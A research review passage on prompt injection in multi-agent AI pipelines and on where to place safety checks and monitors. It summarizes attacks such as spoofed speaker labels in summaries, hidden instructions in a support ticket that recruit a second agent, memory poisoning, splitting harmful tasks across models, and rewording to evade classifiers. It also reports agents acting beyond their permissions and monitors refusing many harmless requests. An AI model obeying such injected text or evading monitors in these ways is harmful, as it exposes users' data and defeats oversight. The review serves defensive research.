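In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured the effect without an attacker. Models acting as monitors had to approve or refuse risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to company data. Each monitor read a note stating that the action was authorized. Some versions of the note labeled this as another agent's unverified claim. Removing the label raised approval from 5% to 60% on the small model Llama-3.1-8B and from 48% to almost 100% on GPT-4o-mini.

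Hu then had other models process the marked notes in ordinary ways. Summarizers dropped the warning entirely in 10% to 13% of cases, and models that compressed notes for storage dropped it in 36% to 90%. When a note passed through both steps before reaching the monitor, approval of risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%, depending on the monitor.

The lost warning explains only part of that rise. A better summarizer kept the warning's wording 98% of the time, yet the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. Hu points out that the chain also changed the length and assertiveness of the notes. The warning also didn't make the monitors good at telling risky requests from harmless ones, since they refused 47% to 100% of harmless requests when it was present. Most of the models were small, so the percentages may not apply to the models that companies now use.

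How the software stores the source of a text strongly affects whether a summary attributes injected text to the user. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) studied coding agents that summarize their own history when it grows too long. The harnesses of five agents first turned the history into plain text with written speaker labels. When an attacker imitated those labels in a file or web page, the summary recorded a false approval as the user's own in 87% to 100% of attempts. Four other harnesses kept the speaker's role in a separate data field, and the same attack never succeeded against them. The false text often reached their summaries too, but they attributed it to a document.

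This is more encouraging than Ye and colleagues' results. A model that writes summaries can apparently use a text's source well if the software preserves it, at least against this attack. But every later handoff has to preserve the source too. Ordinary software can also catch some false attributions afterwards. Dabirsiaghi compared what each summary attributed to the user with the user's messages, which caught 77% of the false approvals and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content.

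An agent can pass injected instructions to its own later sessions through long-term memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents build memories from web pages, emails and tool results, then retrieve them as trusted knowledge. An attacker has to get the text into memory only once. Attacks succeeded about half the time across the two agent systems they tested. Defenses designed for prompt injection gave incomplete protection, partly because some planted texts looked like ordinary facts and contained no command to detect.

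### A support ticket that recruited a second agent

ServiceNow, which sells software for managing support tickets and other office work, offers a set of AI agents called Now Assist. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, demonstrated an injection that passed between two of them.

One agent read and categorized support tickets, and the other could read and edit records. Costello created a user account that could submit tickets but not read other people's, and used it to submit a ticket with instructions hidden in its description. An administrator then had the first agent process the ticket. The agent followed the instructions and recruited the second agent, which copied text into that ticket from another one that the account had no permission to read.

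The agents could do this because they act with the privileges of the person who starts the task, in this case the administrator. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a malicious user an administrator and, where email was set up, to send data out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout but did not stop the attacks. Checking the administrator's request would not have caught the attack either, because the request was harmless.

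Default settings made the recruitment possible. Agents that a customer publishes to the same channel automatically join one team, and the software lets them find and call on each other. ServiceNow told AppOmni it intended this behavior, and updated its documentation. According to The Hacker News (2025), Costello called the discovery alarming because the behavior was not a bug.

Costello recommends that a person approve the actions of powerful tools, and that customers put agents with different duties on separate teams. AppOmni also recommends its own monitoring product, which it announced the same month the case made the news (AppOmni, 2025). The demonstration shows that the attack works in a commercial product under default team settings, but AppOmni does not report that any criminal has used the attack.

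### Fourteen routes through a financial pipeline

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tried to compare how dangerous different routes through a pipeline are, which single demonstrations do not show. In their pipeline, which analyzes financial filings, an orchestrator directs five other agents that retrieve documents, run code, analyze data, check compliance and write the output. The attacker can control some of the content the agents process, but not the agents themselves. An attack succeeds if it makes an agent act outside its permitted role.

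Paul and Nandy listed 14 attack routes and tried 50 attack texts on each. Three routes go through the user's input, and these attacks succeeded 19% of the time. Four go through tool results, including retrieved documents and the descriptions of the tools, and these succeeded 43% of the time. Another four use messages between agents, for example by making an agent's reply look like a system message, and these succeeded 31% of the time. The last three disrupt the orchestrator's work, such as its choice of which agent gets a task, and these succeeded 28% of the time.

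All these attacks faced agents whose prompts already told them to reject unauthorized requests. Paul and Nandy then added four defenses, separately and together:

- Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature to every message between agents, with a record of which agents contributed to it.
- Sanitizing checks every message that enters or leaves an agent for its format, its length and any hidden instructions.
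- Privilege limits restrict each agent to the tools its role requires.
- Anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns in who sends messages to whom, how many and with what content.

| Defense | User input | Tool results | Between agents | Through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitizing | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
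| Privilege limits | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

At face value, the table supports matching defenses to channels. Signing has the largest effect on messages between agents, sanitizing on tool results, and anomaly detection on the orchestrator. All four defenses together work better than any one alone. But several figures are hard to reconcile with Paul and Nandy's own description of the defenses.

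Sanitizing is the clearest example of a check at every boundary, yet it left attacks between agents unchanged at 31%. One of the four routes for these attacks uses very long replies to push the receiving agent's instructions out of its context. Paul and Nandy state that the sanitizer limits message length to prevent this. Stopping that route alone would have lowered the category's average to 24%. The sanitizer may not have run on these messages in the test, or it may have failed on all of them. The same kind of check cut attacks through tool results from 43% to 9.5%, so the result does not show that checking every handoff is useless.

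### What a signature proves

An agent's software signs a message by combining it with a secret key that only that agent holds. The receiving agent can then verify which agent sent the message and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the sender was compromised.

In Paul and Nandy's threat model, the attacker plants text that an agent reads, and the agent then passes on the harmful content. The agent's software would give that message a valid signature, as it would any other. Signing should therefore block messages forged by an outsider, but not harmful messages from a compromised agent. Paul and Nandy nevertheless report that signing reduced successful attacks between agents by 91%. Two possible explanations, neither described in the paper, are that the tests inserted unsigned messages directly into the channel or that the receiving agents used the record of contributors to reject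 some messages.

Paul and Nandy say signing stopped three of the four routes between agents. The fourth, very long replies, succeeded 28% of the time before signing. If signing had no effect on it, the average for the category would be 7%, not 2.8%.

Lee and Tiwari had already tested a simpler way to identify senders, which was to begin each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. Alone, this reduced successful attacks by only 5%. Marking agents' text with a special symbol alone still let 76% of attacks through, but using the name and symbol together stopped all of them. Those attacks were handwritten, and Lee and Tiwari warn that automatically generated ones may get past such defenses.

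A record of contributors could do more than a signature if ordinary software enforced a rule based on it. For example, the insurer's software could hold any payment whose record includes an outside website until a person confirms the amount. The record would have to list the documents and tool results behind a message as well as the agents, and a summary's record would have to include the sources of everything it summarizes.

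Paul and Nandy's totals also contain errors. They state that all four defenses together reduced attack success to 4.2% overall, but averaging the combined results across the 14 routes gives 3.2%. Some individual percentages do not fit the design either. Four routes with 50 attempts each make 200 attempts, so a rate for that group should be a multiple of 0.5%, but 2.8%, 4.6% and 1.2% are not. They do not mention using a different number of attempts for the defense tests.

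The baseline rates fit the design, but they come from three models released in 2024, and each is the highest rate among the three. Paul and Nandy refined the attack texts to get past the agents' prompts but did not adapt them to the four defenses. They cite a review in which adaptive attackers beat leading defenses more than 85% of the time. The table is therefore more useful as a list of defenses to test on each channel than as a measure of how well they work.

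### Following an attack from stage to stage

A success rate for a whole pipeline does not show where an attack gained or lost strength. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, developed a way to find out. They studied a research assistant that, in a fixed order, searches the web and a document collection, summarizes what it finds, refines the summary through further searches, and writes a final report.

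The researchers inserted attacks either in the user's request or directly in the search results. Inserting them directly in the results ensured that these attacks could not fail just because the search never found the page. The researchers scored the output of each of the three writing stages from 0 (no sign of the attacker's goal) to 1 (complete success). They tested 22 attack scenarios with 21 attack texts each and ran each text five times, for a total of 2,310 runs.

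Attacks in the search results weakened, with the average score falling from 0.38 after the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. Ghosh and colleagues say the two later stages reduced risk by 68% and 65%, but the scores fit only if those are the percentages that remained after each stage. The average score for harmful requests from the user went from 0.42 to 0.44. The difference is likely because each rewrite drops material unrelated to the user's request, including some of the planted text.

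This suggests that injected text does not always gain strength as it passes between models. The scenario with an injection designed to copy itself from stage to stage never succeeded in 105 runs. But 19 of the 22 scenarios succeeded at least once, and the final report sometimes included the attacker's links. The scores are approximate because most came from a judging model that exactly matched a person's score on only 77% of 99 sampled reports. The study also covered just one pipeline, whose tools could search but could not move money or change records.

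In a second experiment, Ghosh and colleagues tested defenses against 2,200 harmful requests, 200 in each of 11 categories such as weapons and hate speech. They disguised the requests as scientific research topics. For each run, they calculated a propagation rate, the share of the workflow's stages whose output showed that the attack had succeeded. An attack that succeeded at two of five stages would have a rate of 40%.

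The researchers then added safety rules to the prompts of the summarizing and refining stages and placed a guard model (a small model trained to recognize harmful content) at the final stage. The share of successful attacks fell from 24.0% (about 528 requests) to 3.7% (about 81). The propagation rate fell in every category.

These figures are good evidence that the defenses work together against harmful requests. But every request came from the user, so the figures do not measure how well the defenses would stop an instruction that enters through a web page and passes between models.

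The experiment also does not isolate the effect of where a defense is placed. It mainly compares a pipeline with no added defenses to one with both a guard model at the end and rules in the earlier prompts. These defenses differ in type as well as location, and either might have produced most of the improvement. Measuring the effect of placement would require running the same guard model at each stage in turn, and then at all stages together.

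## Do checks at every stage stop more attacks than one check?

To test the effect of where checks are placed, researchers need attacks that enter at different stages and checks they can switch on one at a time. Xiao, Wang and Sun (2026), in *S³*, built both for an agent that does simulated household chores with tools such as "put", "pour" and "turn on". It is a single agent with no handoffs, but it still works in several stages: it reads a request, retrieves memories, makes a plan, chooses a tool call, runs it and reads the result.

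### One check at a time

The benchmark contains 675 task instances. In the main tests, each task combines a harmless chore with a hazardous one. For example, the agent has to move a book to a table, with an added instruction to put a credit card in the microwave and turn it on. A successful defense prevents the hazard and lets the agent finish the chore.

The hazard can enter in six ways:

- Direct injection puts the hazardous instruction in the user's request.
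- Memory poisoning plants a false memory that contains a hazardous request and a plan for it.
- A planning backdoor is a hidden rule in the agent's standing instructions, which a keyword in the request activates.
- A swapped tool call replaces the agent's harmless choice with a hazardous one.
- A changed environment makes the household unsafe while a harmless tool call is running.
- An injected tool result contains the hazardous instruction.

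The swapped tool call and the changed environment simulate accidents. The other four are attacks.

Xiao and colleagues had an AI agent convert six existing safety designs, each suited to one stage, into instructions for a guard agent, a separate model that monitors the household agent. They ran the guard with one check at a time and then with all six. The table gives the share of tests in which the hazard succeeded.

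| Where the guard checks | Direct injection | Poisoned memory | Planning backdoor | Swapped tool call | Changed environment | Injected tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 100% | 100% | 100% | 57.8% | 95.6% | 54.8% |
| User's request | 39.3% | 100% | 100% | 64.4% | 95.6% | 56.3% |
| Memory | 100% | 0% | 98.5% | 55.6% | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| Plan | 8.9% | 0% | 3.0% | 51.1% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
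| Tool call, before it runs | 2.2% | 0% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 97.8% | 1.5% |
| Environment, after the tool runs | 1.5% | 0% | 0.7% | 2.2% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Tool result | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% | 95.6% | 0% |
| All six | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The checks on the request, the memory and the tool result each helped against the hazard that enters at their own stage but did little against the others. The check on tool calls did far better because every attack has to produce a hazardous tool call to cause harm, wherever it enters. It missed the changed environment, which no rule about tool calls could have caught because the call itself was harmless.

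A single check on tool calls held the success rate of each of the four attacks to 2.2% or less. The percentages are consistent with 135 tests per attack, so 2.2% is probably three successful attacks. The full system therefore had only a very small advantage in stopping attacks.

The check that runs after the tool kept the rate of each of the six hazards at 2.2% or less, partly by correcting unsafe actions after the agent had taken them. For example, if the agent has poured water on an appliance, the guard switches the appliance off and removes the water. It may not be possible to correct a completed payment in this way.

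### What the other five checks add

The positions differ more in how often the agent still finished the user's chore safely.

| Where the guard checks | Direct injection | Poisoned memory | Planning backdoor | Swapped tool call | Changed environment | Injected tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call, before it runs | 88.1% | 89.6% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 0% | 79.3% |
| Environment, after the tool runs | 68.9% | 76.3% | 96.3% | 4.4% | 100% | 74.8% |
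| All six, blocking only | 0% | 0% | 14.8% | 0% | 0% | 8.9% |
| All six, with recovery | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

An injection may make the agent ignore its earlier instructions and abandon its original task. Blocking the dangerous tool call prevents the harm but does not return the agent to that task. A check on the tool result can remove the injected text before the agent reads it. Used alone in tests with injected tool results, this check let the agent finish its task safely every time, compared with 79.3% of the time for the check on tool calls.

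The third row shows that early detection is not enough, because six checks saved almost none of the chores when the guard only blocked what it detected. All the other rows include a recovery step, in which the guard removes the hazardous part and tells the agent how to continue. With recovery, even the single check on tool calls saved most chores outside the changed-environment tests. For the insurer, a check at point 4 should delete the garage's hidden sentence and pass on the rest of the page, because stopping the whole run would leave an honest claimant unpaid.

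Xiao and colleagues also tested two existing defenses that work at several stages, and the single check on tool calls stopped more attacks than either. LlamaFirewall, a guardrail toolkit, let direct injection succeed 58.5% of the time. It mainly looks for signs that the agent has departed from the user's instructions, so it can approve a dangerous action that the user's own prompt requests. SafeHarness, which has four layers of defense, kept the success rates of the four attacks between 3.7% and 6.7%, but the agent finished safely in only 3.0% of the planning-backdoor tests.

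Xiao and colleagues caution that the rules behind the best single checks were tailored to the hazards in their benchmark. A rule against putting metal in a microwave is easy to write once the hazard is known. General-purpose checks on tool calls can do much less. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on agents doing office work and recovered 19.9% of failures, mostly ordinary mistakes such as skipping a required step.

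The S³ experiment also changes the type of check along with its position, so it cannot fully separate their effects. S³ has many enforcement points, but one guard agent makes the decisions at all of them, in 10 to 16 calls per task on average. The results therefore support checking in many places, but not necessarily using many independent guard agents.

### Checks between agents

Oracle's MAS-Guard provides better evidence about pipelines with handoffs. It has checks inside agents, which cover user inputs, tool calls and tool results, and system-level checks, which cover messages between agents and the application's outer inputs and outputs. Kachuee and colleagues switched both kinds on and off while agents running GPT-5.6 Terra faced attacks from six test sets.

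Overall, attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time without checks, 7.8% with only the checks inside agents, 22.0% with only the system-level checks, and 4.8% with both. More than half of the attacks came from the two test sets with a single agent, so the system-level checks look almost useless in these averages. Separating the test sets and weighting each by its number of attacks gives a different result.

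| Checks | Four multi-agent test sets | Two single-agent test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 38.1% |
| Inside agents only | 10.8% | 5.3% |
| System level only | 5.1% | 36.2% |
| Both | 5.0% | 4.7% |

In the multi-agent tests, system-level checks alone did almost as well as both together. The clearest case is ACIArena, a test set of attacks that spread from agent to agent. Checks inside agents barely changed the attack success rate, from 24.0% to 23.8%, while system-level checks cut it to 11.1%. In another test, a request turned a quiz for one student into access to every student's records. The checks inside the agent allowed it, but a system-level check flagged it as beyond the agent's role.

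Nearly all the system-level benefit came from having a model read the messages. Fixed checks on routes, formats and permitted capabilities reduced the overall rate only from 27.1% to 26.4%. As in S³, the defense had some advantage on this benchmark, because an AI coding agent wrote each application's rules after reading sample cases from the same test sets.

*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of position by using the same check, or gate, at six places. Its pipeline has a planner, three workers and a model that combines the workers' answers. Each gate compares every sentence with 20 known attack phrases and blocks text that is too similar. With all six gates on, direct injection succeeded 3% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 10% on Llama-3.1-8B, both small open models. Removing only the gate at the entrance raised these rates to 73% and 77%. Removing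 any one of the other gates had no effect on either model.

When the check at the first gate was removed, the later copies did not make up for it, presumably because the planner had already rewritten the attack. Hossain and colleagues tested this only with direct injections, which enter at the first gate, so the later checks may still help against attacks that enter further along.

Attacks reworded to avoid the phrase list got past all six gates. They succeeded 60% of the time on Qwen and 57% on Llama, compared with 63% and 57% without gates. Each condition used only 30 questions, but the result makes sense because all six gates used the same rule and so missed the same rewordings.

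The number of attacks a gate blocks can also be misleading. The gate on tool results blocked all 30 attacks on each of five models, but four of those models followed none of them when the gates were off.

### Tool results or tool calls?

An action check has trouble with false facts, such as the dishonest garage's claim of pre-approval. In *PIPES*, Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh (2026) give a similar example. A user asks an agent to order from the highest-rated restaurant. One restaurant is rated 3.9, but its owner, the attacker, writes in a description field that the rating is now 4.9. The agent orders there, and a check on the action finds nothing wrong because the order fits both the request and the data the agent has read.

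Kariyappa and colleagues compared four defenses. The action guardrail is a model that reviews each tool call. PromptArmor removes injected text from tool results. DRIFT removes injected text and also checks each call against a plan. PIPES, their own design, screens tool results using information about who controls each part and what that part should contain. For example, a restaurant's description can be a source on its food but not on the platform's ratings.

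An attacking model had up to ten attempts at each case, and after each failure it could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defense. The agent was Gemma 4 31B. The table averages the results across three kinds of task in each of two benchmarks, VitaBench (deliveries, in-store services and travel bookings) and AgentDyn (shopping, GitHub and daily life).

| Defense | Position | Attack success, VitaBench | Attack success, AgentDyn | Tasks completed without attack, AgentDyn |
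|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 89.4% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
| Action guardrail | Tool calls | 38.6% | 3.3% | 80.0% |
| PromptArmor | Tool results | 19.1% | 48.3% | 96.7% |
| DRIFT | Both | 17.9% | 5.0% | 81.7% |
| PIPES | Tool results | 2.8% | 1.7% | 100% |

Reviewing tool calls worked much better than PromptArmor's screening on AgentDyn and much worse on VitaBench. The attackers' goals probably explain the difference, since a tool call unrelated to the user's request is easier to spot than an order from the wrong restaurant. DRIFT, which checks at both positions, came close to the better of those two results on AgentDyn and slightly beat it on VitaBench. This is a good reason to use two checks when the kind of attack can't be predicted. But PIPES did better than DRIFT on both benchmarks while checking at only one position, so the information available to a check can matter more than the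 number of checks.

With the more resistant GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, average attack success across VitaBench and AgentDyn fell from 21.6% without a defense to 1.1% with PIPES. The samples are small, with 135 attacks on VitaBench and 60 on AgentDyn. PIPES also checks only whether a source has the authority to make a statement, not whether the statement is true. In the claims pipeline, it could remove the garage's statement that the insurer has approved a repair, because a garage has no authority over approvals. It would probably let through an inflated price of €4,800, because a garage's page should contain prices.

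Covering only tool results also leaves out some routes into an agent. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran the OpenClaw agent on a real virtual machine with test email and chat accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet. They tried 169 attacks on each of five models, with goals such as stealing files or transferring money.

| Model | Group chat (15 attacks) | Email (50) | Local documents (50) | Code repositories (4) | Online tutorial posts (50) | All (169) |
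|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

Group chat was the most vulnerable route because OpenClaw labels messages from anyone in the group as user text. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the most attacks overall, but 15 of the 18 attacks that succeeded against it came through group chat, so even a perfect check on tool results would have missed them.

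Zhao and colleagues then added two layers of defense to the agent running GPT-5.3-Codex. A filter scans prompts and retrieved text for suspicious patterns, and a rule-based check allows each tool call, blocks it or sends it to a person. The filter only supplies evidence, so the decision to run a tool is still made at the tool call. The attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%, counting calls sent to a person as stopped. In ordinary work, the defense interrupted nine of 899 tool calls.

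The result depends on seven rules that Zhao and colleagues wrote for this environment, such as one protecting wallet credentials. They do not claim the defense would work elsewhere. The headline figure also measures the two layers together, so it does not show how much the early filter contributed.

### How far to trust the success rates

A benchmark cannot show the value of a second check if the first already stops every attack in it. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Indirect Prompt Injections* when they put simple filters on both sides of an agent's tools. One filter removes unnecessary private data from tool calls, and the other rewrites tool results to remove suspicious instructions.

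On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent, the call filter alone cut attack success from 57.7% to 18.2%, and the result filter alone cut it to 0%. Using both also gave 0%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 74.1% with the result filter alone to 58.4% with both. The result filter left no attacks for the call filter to stop, so this test can't show whether adding a second filter helps when the first one misses some attacks.

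Bhagwatkar and colleagues then tried stronger attacks on one part of AgentDojo. Some disguised the injection as harmless background data, and others came from a model that revised its attempts over ten rounds. The attacks' success rate against the result filter rose from 0% to 30%, and PromptArmor let through 75.5%. The main results for these attacks do not cover the two filters used together, so it is unclear whether the call filter would have caught some of the 30%.

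Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found scoring errors in popular benchmarks. Agent Security Bench gave agents the attacker's tools even when the agents had not selected them, then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. Without this forced selection, attack success against an undefended agent fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. They recommend that researchers stop relying on Agent Security Bench scores. The benchmark is one of the two single-agent test sets in the MAS-Guard experiment, so that experiment may overstate the benefit of the checks inside agents. The other set, in which attacks make an agent do pointless reasoning, still shows a drop from 34.5% to 0%.

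Testing defenses against weak attacks is a more general problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero. It used automated attackers that adapted to each defense, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, including three of the four filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. They succeeded 71% of the time against the fourth filter, PIGuard.

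Nasr and colleagues say that stacking more filters does not solve the problem, and that their attacks got past combinations too. This is a serious objection to repeating one kind of filter at every stage. But they evaluated the 12 defenses in isolation, and all 12 relied on a model or classifier to behave correctly under attack. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about fixed rules on actions, or about combining such rules with filters.

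Later studies support this distinction. *AutoDojo* (2026) retested ten defenses with newly generated attacks. Five had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but four of those five let more attacks through in the new test. PIGuard, for example, let through 28%, up from 0%. The exception was Progent, which applies fixed rules to tool calls outside the model. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), attacks that adapted to the defense succeeded up to 50% of the time against defenses that had scored well on fixed attacks.

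A single exit check can also stop attacks if the harmful content has to pass through it in a recognizable form. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model protected in nine ways. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That kind of filter could keep another customer's account number out of the insurer's letter.

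Fixed attacks have also become less informative because models have improved. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the strongest models have resisted nearly all the attacks in the standard fixed benchmarks since fall 2025, so almost any check added to such a model will appear to work. Adaptive attacks can also fail without showing that a model is robust. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, describes an adaptive attacker that never got enough feedback to improve, and explicitly does not count the attacker's failure as evidence of robustness.

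Most of the evidence on where to place checks comes from attacks prepared in advance, including those in S³, MAS-Guard, LivePI and Paul and Nandy's 14 routes. S³ labels one of its attack patterns "adaptive", but it is a fixed sentence telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. PIPES is the exception because its attacker started afresh against each defense and learned from every failure. Its comparison of tool results with tool calls therefore deserves more weight, although an attacker with more than ten attempts, or with a stronger model than Gemma 4 31B, might well raise all of the attack success rates.

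## Can a check that sees one step judge the whole task?

Most of the attacks described so far contain an instruction or action that a good enough check could recognize on its own. An attacker can avoid this by splitting a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, which is called task decomposition.

Suppose a thief breaks into a customer's account with the insurer. The thief asks to change the contact email on Monday and the bank details on Tuesday, then asks for payment of an open claim on Wednesday. Honest customers send the same three requests. A check that reads one request at a time cannot distinguish the thief's requests from theirs, so it flags both equally often. If it flags each request independently with probability *p*, the chance that it flags at least one of *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and three requests, it flags about 3% of thieves and 3% of honest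 customers. Making the check stricter raises both rates equally.

*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) reports the same problem in experiments with attacks split across several agents. When every fragment looked benign, a stronger local classifier did not help. Detection recovered only when the researchers changed what the monitor could observe.

The benchmark in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) splits 253 harmful tasks in this way. Each task becomes about six subtasks, none of which contains both a capability and the specific details that make it harmful. The paper tested whether the subtasks looked benign by showing them to three guard models without the original task or the neighboring steps.

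### Splitting the work between models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave an early demonstration with pairs of models. In each pair, one model was capable but refused malicious requests, and the other was weaker but rarely refused. The attacker gave the hard, harmless part of a task to the capable model and the easy, malicious part to the weaker one.

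In one test, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote a secure program, and Llama 2 70B edited it to add the flaw. GPT-4 judged that the pair succeeded in 43% of 300 cases. When one model did both steps, Llama succeeded in about 3% of cases and Claude in none, so splitting the task achieved little without a second model. Weaker models that could already do some of the work gained less. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, went from 25% alone to 31% with Claude's help.

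The attacker asked Claude for secure code, so a check there had no grounds for blocking the request. The request to Llama was openly malicious, and a check there could have caught it. But an attacker can run an open model like Llama on private hardware without any checks, so nobody in a position to object sees the malicious step.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation that relied on splitting attacks into technical jobs that each looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to divide each attack into jobs such as scanning for vulnerabilities and testing passwords, which Claude subagents carried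 out. The group's software kept track of the overall attack and combined results from many sessions.

The attackers also told Claude, falsely, that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Anthropic reports that their activity was eventually detected because it was sustained, but by then the campaign was under way. This supports looking at many steps together, although Anthropic does not explain which signals exposed the group.

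The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports it among every class of cyberattacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

### Reading the conversation as it grows

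One remedy is a sequential monitor, which rereads the conversation after each new message. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed a lightweight version that estimates how likely it is that the requests so far serve a harmful goal.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares this design with several others. Its tests include split tasks of 3 to 13 requests each and prompt injections that arrive in tool results. Each monitor gave suspicion scores from 1 to 10, and the researchers chose thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless runs.

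They also measured whether the first flag came at a useful time. In one example, the agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag between messages 25 and 68 counts as well timed. The table gives results with Gemma 4 26B as the monitor.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks caught | Split tasks caught at the right time | Injections caught | Injections caught at the right time |
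|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Whole conversation, judging what the tasks add up to | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotes that another model extracts from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Reading the whole conversation cut the share of missed split tasks from about 22% to 4%. But the one-message monitor did much better than the argument about the thief would lead us to expect. In many of these runs, the agent did something openly harmful several requests before the end. The agent had also read the whole conversation, so its messages may have revealed a purpose that the separate requests hid. A local check on an agent's actions can therefore catch some split tasks that a local check on requests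 would miss.

The monitor that judged the conversation's overall content did no better than chance on injections. Every injection run in the benchmark contains the attacker's text, even the harmless runs in which the agent ignores it, so a monitor that reacts to the text flags harmful and harmless runs alike. Pramod and colleagues count the flagged harmless runs as false positives, though an insurer might want to know that a garage's page contained an attack on its agent, even if the attack failed.

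Most of the flags scored as badly timed came early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag prevents the harm, but a monitor that flags preparation will also stop honest people who are preparing something else. Monitors also had trouble with refusals. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

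Even the 10% limit on false positives would be too high for many businesses. If 100 of the insurer's 100,000 claims were fraudulent, a monitor with the second row's catch rate would flag about 96 of them, along with up to 9,990 honest ones. The benchmark is also synthetic, since one model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results. Its main results do not include attackers who adapt to the monitor.

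### Judging a reply with the conversation behind it

A harmful answer can also be unrecognizable without the question. Anthropic's earlier safeguard against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction used one classifier on the user's prompt and another on the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got around it. They scattered the pieces of a request through a harmless document and had the model reassemble them. They also got the model to answer in substitute words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical ingredients, which a classifier that saw only the output could not interpret.

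Anthropic's replacement is an exchange classifier. It assesses the prompt, then reads the reply in batches as the model produces it, each time along with the preceding conversation. In attack exercises, people found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the old system over 695,000 attempts and two in the new one over 226,000, which is about half as many per attempt.

This is weaker evidence than it appears. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and chance alone would give two or fewer about one time in five. The new system also used a larger model to judge outputs, so the extra context may not explain the whole improvement. However, the time needed to find the worst attacks also supports an improvement. Four attacks on the old system got detailed answers to all eight test questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier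 did so, and it took 100 hours.

Cunningham and colleagues' final version screens every exchange with a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability but no method that worked on all eight questions.

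An exchange covers only one model's conversation. An exchange classifier placed around the insurer's assessment model would read the findings at point 5 and the amount owed at point 6, but not the web page from point 4 unless the retrieval model had passed it on.

### AgentDoG 1.5 and the last moment before the reply

A trajectory guard can read that page because it receives the full record of the run. *AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of such guards from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The models are small, with 0.8 billion to 8 billion parameters.

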